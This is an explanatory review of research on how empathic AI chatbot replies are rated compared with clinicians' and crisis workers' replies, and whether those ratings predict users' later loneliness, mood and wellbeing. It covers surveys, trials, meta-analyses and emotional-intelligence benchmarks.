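# Rated empathy of AI responses and the later wellbeing of users

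## What is rated, and what counts as a wellbeing outcome

Chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, now answer many messages about grief, stress and loneliness. Researchers who study the quality of these answers mostly ask people to rate them, and readers usually rate the chatbots' replies as more empathic than those of doctors, therapists or crisis workers. Far fewer researchers have followed users for weeks to see whether they became less lonely or less depressed. The two kinds of study can give different results. The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university in which a chatbot expressed more empathy towards first-year students than their human texting partners did, but only the students who texted a human were less lonely two weeks later.

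### How many people turn to AI for support

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship or emotional support vary widely, mainly because surveys ask different questions. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 UK adults who matched the census on age, gender and race. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The question was broad, combining all three purposes and counting voice assistants as well as chatbots. Most users (68%) had gone to a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, and only 5% to a product built for companionship.

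Newer British figures come from narrower questions. For its *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, the communications regulator Ofcom commissioned a survey of 2,081 adults in August and September 2026. Of these, 64% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Among those users, 8% had done so for mental health or wellbeing and 12% for personal advice, or roughly 5% and 8% of all adults surveyed. Someone who chats with ChatGPT on a dull evening could truthfully say yes to the 2025 question and no to Ofcom's, so the difference between 33% and 5% is not evidence of a decline. The 31% reported in Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) is a share of regular users of language models, not of all adults, and it includes people who wanted help with a decision.

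US estimates vary in the same way. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of all US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026), which draws on the same February survey, reports that the share who get emotional support was twice as high among the youngest adults. Three months later, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University asked internet-using adults about "social, emotional and personal purposes" and found a share of 27%. The share is much smaller when conversations are counted instead of people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an estimate by Anthropic that 2.9% of all conversations with its model Claude are of this emotional kind.

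Estimates vary even more for young people. KJZZ's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) covers a survey of 5,500 American schoolchildren aged 9 to 17 by the JED Foundation, a mental health charity. Nearly two thirds used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either as companions or when they were stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. In an Ofcom survey of British children of about the same age who use chatbots, 9% said they had turned to one for company or someone to talk to. Even the lowest adult figure, 4% of American adults, represents about ten million people.

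### Four things called empathy

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Davis says of empathy, "Everybody comes up with a definition, but nobody agrees." He and his coauthors complain of a "jingle fallacy" in the research, the assumption that two processes are the same because they share a name. They would prefer that researchers making a claim name the particular process they mean instead of using the general word.

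For replies written by AI, four meanings need to stay apart. Suppose a woman tells a friend that her father has died. The friend may feel some of the grief herself, which psychologists call experience sharing or vicarious affect. She may also work out what the woman is thinking and feeling. This is perspective taking, and she can do it without any grief of her own. What she then says or writes is expressed empathy, meaning signs of understanding and care in the text of a reply, whoever or whatever wrote it. Perceived empathy is the woman's own impression that her friend has understood and cares. (Many psychologists add compassion, a concern for the sufferer together with a wish to help. Like shared grief, it belongs to the friend's state of mind and not to her words.)

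A person who rates a text can judge little beyond the empathy it expresses. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) gave 20 short descriptions of suffering to five undergraduate research assistants and to ChatGPT. They asked for two kinds of reply to each description, one expressing warm concern for the person and one in which the writer shares the person's experience. ChatGPT produced both kinds, although Wenger and colleagues hold that AI has no emotional experience with which to share anyone's suffering. If they are right, a reply can express a shared feeling that its writer does not have, and a rater who sees only the words cannot tell whether the feeling is there.

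A reader can only partly judge whether a reply shows understanding. The reader can check whether it picks up what the message contains, for instance that the daughter had meant to tell her father how much she cared. But only the daughter knows what she left out, so only she can tell whether the reply addressed what hurt her.

It matters who does the rating. A third-party rating is a score from someone who reads the reply but did not have the problem. A recipient rating comes from the person whose problem the reply answers. Researchers most want to know whether recipients felt heard, meaning understood, accepted and cared for. Some teams use a model judge instead of human raters. This is a language model prompted to score another model's replies. Kirk and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4.1 score the replies of 100 models from 1 to 10 for how far each model behaved as if it wanted a relationship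 with the user.

The wording of the questions can blur these categories. Participants in the Wenger experiments rated their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "The response was empathetic" and "Reading this response makes me feel cared for", so one short questionnaire collected both judgements of the text and reports of feelings. In three of the four experiments, participants were also only imagining the problem. They pictured arriving at their parents' house to find an ambulance outside and their father dead, and then rated a reply that someone had written in advance. A person imagining this is probably closer to a third party than to someone whose father has died. Participants in the fourth experiment used experiences from their own lives, so their ratings are recipient ratings in the full sense.

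### From the reply to the outcome

When an outside reader rates a model's reply as empathic, the rating bears on the user's later wellbeing only if three more things happen. First, the user has to find the reply empathic too, which is less certain because the user knows more about the problem and has more at stake. Second, the user has to come back, because hardly anyone expects one kind message to cure loneliness. Third, the repeated conversations have to lead to a change in the user's life that lasts for weeks or months.

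Most published comparisons measure only how empathic a response seems to an outside reader. Their relevance to wellbeing rests on the assumption that responses rated as more empathic also leave users better off later. This is a reasonable starting assumption, because the clients of more empathic human therapists tend to recover somewhat better. In medical research, an empathy rating used this way would be called a surrogate, an early, easy measure that stands in for the later outcome that matters, as blood pressure does for strokes. Some surrogates work well and others have misled doctors for years, and the only way to find out whether one works is to measure both the surrogate and the outcome.

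Kirk and colleagues measured several steps in one trial. Participants talked with a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation they rated how likeable, engaging and helpful it had been. Every Friday they rated statements about their bond with the model, including "I felt that the AI really understands me". Before and after the four weeks, they filled in questionnaires about their lives that did not mention AI.

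Only those last questionnaires measure a wellbeing outcome, meaning a change in loneliness, mood, symptoms, life satisfaction or social contact, measured apart from any opinion of the AI. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 51% of people who use AI for social and emotional purposes agreed that talking to it helps them feel better when they are stressed or upset, and 59% agreed that it gives them the support they need. These are favourable opinions of the AI. They may well be accurate, but a person can hold both and be just as lonely several months later.

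### The outcome scales

Five questionnaires account for most of the wellbeing outcomes in this field. All five predate chatbots of this kind, and psychologists and doctors use them for many other purposes.

| Scale | What it measures | A typical item | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA Loneliness Scale | How lonely a person feels | How often do you feel that you lack companionship? | 20 to 80 (8 to 32 in the eight-item version); higher is lonelier |
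| Lubben Social Network Scale (six items) | Contact with family and friends | How many relatives do you see or hear from at least once a month? | 0 to 30; higher is better connected |
| PHQ-9 | Symptoms of depression | Little interest or pleasure in doing things | 0 to 27; higher is worse |
| GAD-7 | Symptoms of anxiety | Feeling nervous, anxious or on edge | 0 to 21; higher is worse |
| WHO-5 | General wellbeing | I have felt cheerful and in good spirits | 0 to 100; higher is better |

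The UCLA and Lubben scales look similar, but the UCLA scale measures the feeling of loneliness, while the Lubben scale is closer to a count of social contacts. A student in a crowded hall of residence can still score high on the UCLA scale. If people began to spend their evenings with a chatbot and saw less of their friends, their Lubben scores might fall while their UCLA scores stayed the same, at least for a time.

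People describe their past two weeks on the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the WHO-5. On the PHQ-9, they mark each symptom from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), and doctors commonly take a total of 10 or more as a reason to assess someone for a depressive disorder. The two-week window makes these scales fairly insensitive to a pleasant ten-minute conversation, which is an advantage for measuring later wellbeing. To measure the immediate effect, researchers ask about mood just before and just after a conversation, and those ratings can change even if the two-week scores don't.

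Researchers often use short questionnaires to reduce the burden on participants. Kirk and colleagues used the eight-item UCLA scale, the six-item Lubben scale, the WHO-5, and a four-item questionnaire that takes two questions each from the PHQ-9 and the GAD-7. Answers to the 23 questions overlapped a good deal, so the team ran a factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. They called one group emotional health, which covered wellbeing, depression, anxiety and a few of the loneliness items, and the other social health, which covered social connectedness and the rest of the loneliness items. The correlation between the two was 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People with better emotional health therefore tend to have better social health, but many people have one without the other, so a trial that measures only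 depression can miss a change in someone's social life.

### How to read a trial

The JED Foundation's survey also illustrates why surveys can't settle the matter. Young people who used AI when in emotional distress were more likely to report poor mental health. Kayla Anderson, who directs the foundation's research, told KJZZ that the data don't show whether AI use contributes to the problem or troubled students are more likely to turn to AI. Anne Maheux, a developmental psychologist at the University of North Carolina, suspects both happen.

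A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning each participant at random to one of several groups, or arms, so that troubled and untroubled people are spread about evenly across them. If the arms differ at the end by more than chance would explain, the treatment caused the difference. This reasoning applies only to what the researchers randomised. Kirk and colleagues, for example, compared people who had talked with the AI for a month with people in a second study who talked with it just once. They drew both groups from the same pool but did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so they call the comparison non-causal.

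The result also depends on what the control arm does. People often join a study when they feel bad, and many would feel better a month later whatever they did, so improvement within the chatbot arm shows very little by itself. A waiting list corrects for the passage of time, but not for the lift people may get from having a daily task and expecting it to help. An active control, in which the comparison group does some other activity, corrects for more of this. In the texting trial, students in the control arm wrote a one-sentence journal entry each day. Kirk and colleagues' trial compared personal conversations with conversations with the same AI about UK policy, which is a demanding control because both arms got the novelty and the attention. Expectations can still bias the results of nearly all these trials, because participants know whether they are talking to a machine and report their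 own wellbeing.

Two further safeguards are pre-registration and a low dropout rate. Pre-registration is a public record of the planned analysis from before the data came in, which makes it harder to search for a flattering result afterwards. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, the journal article on the texting trial, reports a pre-registered study, and Kirk and colleagues also pre-registered theirs. When many people drop out, an arm can look successful merely because its unhappiest members left. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, 1,820 of the 1,996 people who began the month of conversations finished it, and the arms lost people at similar rates.

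Because trials use different scales, researchers convert their results into a common unit. The standardised mean difference (SMD) is the difference between two group averages, divided by the spread of individual scores (the standard deviation, or SD):

SMD = (average of one arm − average of the other arm) / SD

If PHQ-9 scores in a trial have an SD of 5 points and the chatbot arm ends 2 points below the control arm, the SMD is −0.4. The minus sign means fewer symptoms. By a rough convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. With an effect of 0.2, about 58% of the treated group do better than the average person in the control group, compared with 50% if the treatment had no effect.

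Any such figure is an estimate from a limited number of people, and its confidence interval shows how uncertain it is. If a study were repeated many times, about 95% of its 95% intervals would contain the true value. If an interval contains zero, the data are compatible with no effect. When Kirk and colleagues compared models they had made warm and friend-like with models they had made cool and formal, the difference in social health after a month was 0.04 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This interval contains zero, and even its most favourable end is only half the size conventionally called small. An interval's width matters as much as whether it contains zero, because a trial with thirty people in each arm could produce the same 0.04 with an interval from about −0.5 to 0.5, which would rule out neither a worthwhile benefit nor a real harm.

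## How AI replies come to be rated as more empathic than clinicians' replies

Most of the evidence that AI replies seem more empathic than clinicians' replies comes from one kind of experiment. Researchers collect messages from people who want help, get a human reply and an AI reply to each, and ask other people to score both for empathy, usually without telling them who wrote which. According to APS Observer's *Teaching*, a column for psychology lecturers, this was the most common design among 23 studies that the psychologist Desmond Ong and three colleagues reviewed in 2026.

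*Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?* (2024) reports a typical study. The researchers took 100 real questions from a German website where specialists answer patients, 20 from each of five fields, including paediatrics and general surgery. In August 2023 they entered each question into a new ChatGPT session and asked it to answer as a physician would. They deleted phrases that would reveal who wrote each answer, then put the questions and both sets of answers into online surveys. Patients and specialists scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how "empathetic or friendly" it was, and both groups gave ChatGPT higher scores. None of the raters had asked any of the questions, so these are third-party ratings.

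### The 2023 study of a medical forum

Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) set the pattern with *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*. They drew 195 exchanges at random from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where about 474,000 members can post medical questions and volunteers with verified credentials answer them. The exchanges dated from October 2022, the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so no physician could have used it to write a reply. In December the team entered the same questions into ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5 at the time.

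Five licensed health professionals rated the replies, three for each exchange. They read the question and both replies, in random order, and chose the better reply. They then rated the quality of the information and, separately, "the empathy or bedside manner provided", from 1 (not empathetic) to 5 (very empathetic). They chose ChatGPT's reply in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. Its average empathy score was 3.65, compared with 2.15 for the physicians.

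The paper's headline figure is the share of replies with an average rating of at least 4, the point labelled "empathetic". This was 45.1% for ChatGPT (88 replies) and 4.6% for the physicians (9 replies), a ratio of almost ten to one. With a cut-off of 3 ("moderately empathetic"), the shares are 85.1% and 19.5%, and the ratio falls to about four to one.

One person had splashed bleach in an eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician wrote, "Sounds like you will be fine", advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. ChatGPT said it was sorry to hear what had happened, explained how to rinse the eye for 15 minutes, listed the symptoms that would need a doctor, and then reassured the person that blindness was unlikely. The medical advice was largely the same, but the physician's reply scored 2.33 for empathy and ChatGPT's scored 4.67.

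Raters did not always prefer the reply they scored as more empathic. One person asked about a cough that had lasted for weeks. ChatGPT recommended fluids, a humidifier and a visit to the doctor if the cough continued. The physician suggested a specific drug and raised the possibility of mild asthma. ChatGPT's reply scored slightly higher for empathy, but two of the three raters preferred the physician's.

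All five raters were co-authors of the paper. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that this could have biased the scores, even though the raters did not know who had written each reply. The researchers had also not validated their empathy question beforehand.

### What the pooled studies add up to

Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed this study and 14 later ones, all from 2023 and 2024. In 13 of the 15, at least one AI model scored significantly higher for empathy than the clinicians. In the other two, both about dermatology, the clinicians scored higher. Thirteen studies, including one of the dermatology studies, had suitable figures for a meta-analysis, a weighted average of results from separate studies. The pooled SMD was 0.87 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20).

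Howcroft and colleagues translate this into a 73% chance that an AI reply will seem more empathic than a human one in a head-to-head comparison. The calculation assumes that AI scores and human scores each follow a bell curve with the same SD. Suppose someone picks one AI reply and one human reply at random and subtracts the human score from the AI score. Over many such pairs, the differences also follow a bell curve. Its average is the gap between the two group averages, and its SD is √2 times the original SD, because both scores vary. The chance that the difference is above zero is then

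P(AI reply scores higher) = Φ(SMD / √2) = Φ(0.87 / 1.414) = Φ(0.615) ≈ 0.73

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If there were no difference between AI and human replies, the chance would be 50%. The two ends of the confidence interval give 65% and 80%. (The share of AI replies that beat the average human reply is a different quantity, Φ(0.87), or about 81%.) The paper also equates the result with about two points on a ten-point scale, which is right if scores on that scale have an SD of about 2.3.

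The average covers a very wide range of results. The table applies the same formula to eight of the 13 pooled studies.

| Questions | Who wrote the human replies | SMD (95% interval) | Chance that a random AI reply scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints to a hospital | Patient relations officers | 2.08 (1.27 to 2.88) | 93% |
| Medical questions on Reddit (Ayers and colleagues) | Volunteer physicians | 1.91 (1.67 to 2.15) | 91% |
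| Mental health questions on Reddit | Licensed mental health professionals | 0.97 (0.73 to 1.21) | 75% |
| Queries at an outpatient reception | Reception nurses | 0.79 (0.70 to 0.87) | 71% |
| Messages to an internal medicine clinic | Physicians, nurses and other staff, to their own patients | 0.48 (0.16 to 0.80) | 63% |
| Questions about lupus | Rheumatologists | 0.23 (−0.06 to 0.51) | 56% |
| Questions about multiple sclerosis | Neurologists | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) | 54% |
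| Questions about skin conditions | Dermatologists, to their own patients | −0.99 (−1.52 to −0.46) | 24% |

The review estimates that 97% of the variation between the pooled results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the 73% figure is a poor guide to any particular clinic or forum.

Part of the variation may come from how researchers measured empathy. Most used a single unvalidated question. Only the multiple sclerosis study used an established questionnaire, the ten-item CARE measure, which covers qualities such as listening and understanding. ChatGPT scored 1.38 points higher than clinicians on a scale from 10 to 50, the smallest advantage for AI in any of the pooled studies. The better measure may explain the small advantage, but so may the choice of patient emails, since the study used only four.

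Empathy ratings may also depend on the model. The studies of GPT-4 gave a pooled SMD of 1.03, while those of the older GPT-3.5 gave 0.51, with an interval that included zero. Howcroft and colleagues could not rule out that the difference between the two models was due to chance.

Richter, Buszello and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. Five of the six direct comparisons in their review favoured AI. The four studies with figures they could pool gave an SMD of 1.02 (0.44 to 1.60), or about a 76% chance that a randomly chosen AI reply would be rated more empathic than a randomly chosen clinician's reply. This evidence is only partly new, because the review included both the Reddit study by Ayers and colleagues and the multiple sclerosis study. It appeared in July 2026, but its search ended in March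 2025. No randomised trial met its criteria. Howcroft and colleagues had included one, the reception study, but its empathy scores also came from people who read transcripts.

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared replies to health questions on Reddit from two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with replies from users whom the forum tagged as physicians. Newer models have since replaced these two as well. Assessors rated the replies on ten criteria, including empathy. The physicians' replies drew a significantly larger share of negative ratings on every criterion except references. More than 90% of the ratings of Gemini's empathy were favourable, a level GPT-5 did not reach.

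### What earns the higher scores

The most obvious difference between the replies is length. In the study by Ayers and colleagues, physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's 211. Readers can take a longer reply as a sign of effort, whatever it contains. Among physicians' replies of above-median length, the raters' preference for ChatGPT fell from 78.6% to 71.4%, and among the longest quarter it fell to 62.0%. Even these long replies were rated less empathic than ChatGPT's. Howcroft and colleagues describe a similar result from a study of questions about breast reconstruction, in which medical students rated ChatGPT's full replies as more empathic than those of the surgeons and their staff, but did not rate its brief replies significantly higher.

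Some of the extra words show attention to the patient. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, had eleven trained students rate 13 features of the replies in 65 of the original 195 exchanges. The students were not told that AI was involved. The largest difference was in how hurried the replies seemed. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians scored 2.42 and ChatGPT 1.11 (a standardized mean difference of 1.82). ChatGPT's replies also contained more validation, more reassurance and more signs that the writer had taken in the details of the message. Among the physicians' replies, the features explained 62% of the variation in lay readers' empathy scores, and physicians who offered more warmth and a clearer structure scored higher.

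Models also arrange these features very regularly. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, defined ten "tactics" identifiable in a text. Examples are validation ("You're not overreacting"), paraphrasing what the person said, giving advice, asking questions, and self-disclosure, in which the writer mentions a similar experience. In their first study, annotators marked every tactic in replies to Reddit posts, 303 from three models and 290 from freelancers with a background in psychology. The researchers then represented each reply as a string of letters, with P for a paraphrase, V for validation, A for advice and so on.

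The team searched these strings for a pattern that would fit as many of the AI replies as possible and cover as much of each reply as possible. The longest version was

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+

A question mark means the step is optional, and a plus sign means the tactics in the brackets may repeat in any order. X is the writer expressing their own feeling, such as "I'm so sorry to hear that". I is information, E is encouragement about the person's abilities, and R is reappraisal, a suggestion to see the situation differently. A typical reply therefore restates the problem and tells the person that their feelings make sense. It then gives advice, links the advice to the problem, adds encouragement, and gives more advice. A reply that follows the pattern but stops at one of several earlier points also counts as a match.

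The pattern matched 83% to 90% of the AI replies, depending on the model, and 40% of the human ones. In the AI replies it matched, it covered 85% to 92% of the text. The researchers had fitted the pattern to these same replies, so their second study is the fairer test. It used 1,000 other posts, three newer models, and the top-rated Reddit comment of at least 100 words on each post, with a language model marking the tactics. The pattern matched 60% to 83% of these AI replies but only 6% of the human comments. The Redditors disclosed something personal in 68% of their comments. In the first study, the freelancers did so in 17% of their replies, and the models never did.

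This analysis also weakens the case that length alone explains the models' higher ratings. The freelancers wrote 234 words on average, as many as GPT-4 Turbo and well above the 147 and 166 words of the other two models. Independent raters still gave their replies 3.71 for empathy, compared with 4.14 to 4.20 for the models' replies. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the models score well because people like the template. The counts are consistent with this, but they only describe how models write, so they can't show by themselves that the order of the tactics raises the score. To test that, researchers would need to have people rate the same content in different orders.

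In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton (2026) attributes this way of writing to something like the "wisdom of the crowd", in which the average of many people's guesses is closer to the truth than most individual guesses. A model learns from the writing of very many people, so its reply resembles an average of what they would say, without the clumsy remarks that any one of them might make. As he told the Association for Psychological Science, "We are getting a synthesis of human empathy." If he is right, a model can score highly without any special insight into the person who wrote the message, and we would expect the sameness that Gueorguieva and colleagues measured.

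### Whether the human writers had a fair chance

Doctors who answer strangers on Reddit, unpaid and between other tasks, may write differently to their own patients. Ruben and colleagues make this point about the replies they reused, and warn against concluding that the physicians were inadequate. The pooled studies give this concern some support. The simple average of the SMDs is 1.31 for the five of 13 studies that took their questions from public forums, and 0.62 for the other eight. This comparison is rough because the averages ignore study size and the two groups differ in other ways.

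Only two of the 15 studies in the review made the most realistic comparison, in which clinicians replied to their own patients with access to their records. The results of these two studies were 0.48 and −0.99, both well below the pooled average. Clinicians may write more warmly to people they know, or knowing a patient's history may let them say something a stranger can't. But one of the studies tested GPT-3.5, the weaker model, in dermatology, and the other used an unusual measure, in which reviewers ticked empathy as one of the reasons a draft was useful. Two such studies can't establish whether knowing the patient explains the lower results.

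In *AI is beating doctors at empathy*, Howick (2025), a co-author of the meta-analysis, blames working conditions more generally. He writes that doctors spend about a third of their time on paperwork and records, and that at least a third of general practitioners report burnout. He thinks it unsurprising that people who must follow protocols all day sound less caring than a bot. He also notes that written replies suit a chatbot because they need no tone of voice or body language. Every comparison in the review used text, and even in the one study where patients heard the AI's answers as speech, the raters read a transcript. The results are therefore weak evidence about consultations in which a doctor can nod, pause or notice that someone is close to tears.

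*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) best addresses the objection that the human writers were hurried. Its four pre-registered experiments had 556 participants in total and used short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences. For the first two experiments, ten people wrote compassionate replies, and the researchers kept only those by the five best writers, as judged by seven students and research assistants. For the other two, the human replies came from five volunteers at the Distress Centres of Greater Toronto, who are trained to answer crisis calls. GPT-4 wrote the competing replies.

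The participants rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate in all four experiments. In the first, where nobody knew who wrote each reply, GPT-4 averaged 4.08 on a five-point scale and the selected writers averaged 3.50. In the next two, the researchers told a random half of the participants which replies came from AI. GPT-4's lead over the selected writers was 0.65 points among participants who weren't told and 0.27 among those who were. Its lead over the crisis responders fell similarly, from 0.83 to 0.38. In the final experiment everyone saw the labels, and GPT-4 still led the crisis responders by 3.91 to 3.41. Its lead was larger for bad experiences than for good ones.

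Participants in the final experiment also rated how understanding, validating and caring each reply was. GPT-4 scored higher on all three, especially caring, and these differences statistically accounted for part of its higher compassion ratings.

So the advantage does not depend on careless human writers, since these people knew that their task was to be compassionate and had no medical question to deal with first. GPT-4 also outscored crisis responders, but on a task they had not trained for. They normally talk to callers and can ask them questions, whereas here they had to write a single message in response to an account that the researchers had made up. In a supplementary comparison, readers rated the selected amateurs as no less compassionate than the crisis responders, which suggests that telephone training gives little advantage in this task.

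The advantage also appears outside medicine. Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Empathy*, reviewed this wider literature and named two opposing effects. Readers give higher empathy scores to text that AI wrote (the "AI advantage") but lower scores to text they believe AI wrote, whoever the writer was (the "AI penalty"). *A Meta-Analysis comparing perceptions of human-written and AI-generated empathic responses* is the statistical companion to the review. Gueorguieva and colleagues report that all 19 effects pooled by Ong's team favoured AI, with an average of 0.54. That corresponds to a 65% chance that a random AI reply outscores a random human one, compared with 73% in the medical studies.

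Ruben and colleagues separated the effect of the text from the effect of the label by varying the true author and the stated author independently. ChatGPT's replies scored 3.65 when readers thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. Physicians' replies scored 2.58 when labelled as a physician's and 2.33 when labelled as a chatbot's. The text made far more difference than the label. By contrast, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) reports no sign of a bias against an AI label, with people rating AI-written support as favourably as human-written support, or more so.

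The penalty for replies labelled as AI may also affect blinded studies, because raters may recognise AI replies without a label. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of answers to real questions about medicines in which physicians outperformed ChatGPT, evaluators at three levels of experience correctly identified 98.6% to 100% of the chatbot's answers. If some raters in other blinded studies could also tell, they were in effect reading labelled replies. The AI label lowered scores in most of the studies that varied it, so failed blinding is more likely to have hidden part of AI's advantage than to have created it.

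### Who gave the ratings

Press reports have often attributed these scores to patients. Healthcare Economist's *AI outperforms physicians in answering patient's questions* (2023) concluded that patients prefer AI replies to physicians' replies, citing the study by Ayers and colleagues, in which every rater was a health professional. The Irish Examiner's *ChatGPT responses to patients rated more empathetic than doctors* described the same raters correctly. Two years later, Dunya News attributed the meta-analysis's ratings to patients in its headline, *Patients rate AI as warmer, more empathic than doctors*. Earth.com's *artificial intelligence shows more empathy towards patients than doctors do* opens with the same claim and mentions only much further down that most studies relied on proxies such as doctors and medical students.

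According to Howcroft and colleagues, none of the raters in the 15 studies had asked the questions or written the answers. Howick mistakenly writes in his own article that the raters used validated assessment tools, but the paper reports that 14 of the 15 studies did not use them.

The press claim has some basis, since a few teams recruited people who had the illness in question. In the lupus study, patients who read the English replies scored ChatGPT 1.32 points higher than the rheumatologists on a scale from 0 to 10. Patients who read the Chinese versions scored it only 0.18 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The rheumatologists who rated the same replies clearly preferred ChatGPT in Chinese but had no clear preference in English. A person with lupus probably understands another patient's question better than a medical student would, but is still judging a reply to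 someone else's worry.

The choice of rater can greatly change the result, even when the replies stay the same. Ruben and colleagues gave their 65 exchanges to 1,454 American adults, who each read one question and one reply and imagined that they had asked the question. They rated ChatGPT's replies 0.65 points higher than the physicians' on a five-point scale, while the health professionals in the original study had rated them 1.50 points higher. Some of the difference may come from the labels, which only the American adults saw. Ruben and colleagues also point out that laypeople and physicians define empathy differently. Laypeople think more of the whole relationship with the doctor, which a single reply to a stranger can hardly show.

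## What emotional-intelligence benchmarks measure

Recruiting human raters for every new model is slow and expensive, so researchers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Several are designed to measure emotional intelligence, the ability to recognise, understand and manage one's own and other people's emotions. Some are multiple-choice tests with an answer key. In others, a second model scores the tested model's replies, or plays a troubled user and reports how that user feels as the conversation goes on.

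What a high score means depends on what researchers have checked it against, such as an answer key, expert opinion, another model's judgement or the preferences of real users. For wellbeing, the most useful check would be whether real users feel better later, but none of the teams behind the benchmarks below has reported doing this.

### Tests with an answer key

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists had designed for people. One question says that an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace and asks whether Alfonso most likely feels joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer key for this test is based on appraisal theory, which holds that each emotion follows from a particular way of judging a situation. Relief is the expected answer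 because it follows when something unpleasant ends. A correct answer earns one point, and any other answer earns zero.

| Test | The task | Basis of the key | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the most effective of four actions for someone in a difficult situation | Expert judgement | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Choose the emotion someone feels, or its cause | Appraisal theory | 60% | 78% |
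| GEMOK-Blends | Choose the pair of emotions in a longer story | Theory and data on the signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose two of four thoughts you would have | Research on helpful and harmful coping | 56% | 86% |
| GECo Management | Choose what you would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | Theory of conflict management | 45% | 75% |

Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people, who were mostly students who had taken part in the original validation studies.

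On the two GECo tests, the comparison probably flatters the models. One question describes a boss who ignores your success on an important project and complains that you neglected the others. Two of the four possible thoughts are helpful, such as remembering the client's praise, and the other two blame yourself or the boss. Choosing both helpful thoughts earns one point, choosing one earns half a point, and choosing neither earns nothing. Someone who picked two thoughts at random would average

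(1/6 × 1) + (4/6 × 0.5) + (1/6 × 0) = 0.5

or 50%, hardly less than the 56% that people scored. Most adults can surely tell brooding from acceptance. A likelier explanation is that many of them answered the question honestly, because it asks what they *would* think. A model has no boss to brood about, so its answer shows only what it knows about good coping. Schlegel and colleagues draw a similar distinction between people's best performance and their usual performance, and they see it as an advantage of AI that a model can deliver its best every time.

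The questions may also have been in the models' training data, since the full lists for the STEM, the STEU and the GEMOK-Blends are online. But the models' lead over people was larger on the two GECo tests (30 points each) than on these three (18 to 26 points), although honest answers may have lowered people's GECo scores. Better evidence against memorisation comes from the second half of the study, in which ChatGPT-4 wrote 105 new scenarios in the style of the originals. Readers judged that 88% of them had no close match among the originals, and in a trial with 467 people the new tests were about as hard overall as the old ones. A model that had only memorised the answers could hardly have written such tests.

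For *EmoBench*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2024) wrote 400 questions in English and Chinese to detect models that rely on familiar patterns. Half test understanding, and a model scores on these only if it identifies both the emotion and its cause. In one, a teacher gives F as his highest mark because he thinks it stands for "full", and a student has just received an F on a hard test. The right answer is pride, but models tended to choose disappointment.

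In the other half of the questions, the model must choose the best thing to do or say. Four annotators each divided one point among the options in steps of 0.25, and the option with the highest average was marked correct. In one question, Peter's best friend jokes that Peter is the reason their group keeps losing at video games. Models usually chose an apology and a promise to improve. The annotators preferred a joke in return, because an earnest apology doesn't suit teasing between close friends. In results from 2024 that are now outdated, the best model, GPT-4, scored about 60% on the understanding questions and 76% on the practical ones in English, below the average of a small human sample.

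Answer keys make scoring easy and repeatable, but a model can choose the right option without being able to write a helpful reply. The scores may also reflect general ability more than anything specific to emotions. Paech (2023) created the original EQ-Bench, in which models estimated how strongly the characters in a dialogue felt various emotions. Across models, the scores had a correlation of 0.97 with those on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge. By contrast, among the people in the Schlegel study, the original emotional tests had an average correlation of only 0.24 with a vocabulary test. Some correlation across models was inevitable because large models tend to beat small ones at almost everything, but at 0.97 the emotional test added very little information beyond the academic exam.

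### Replies scored by a model judge

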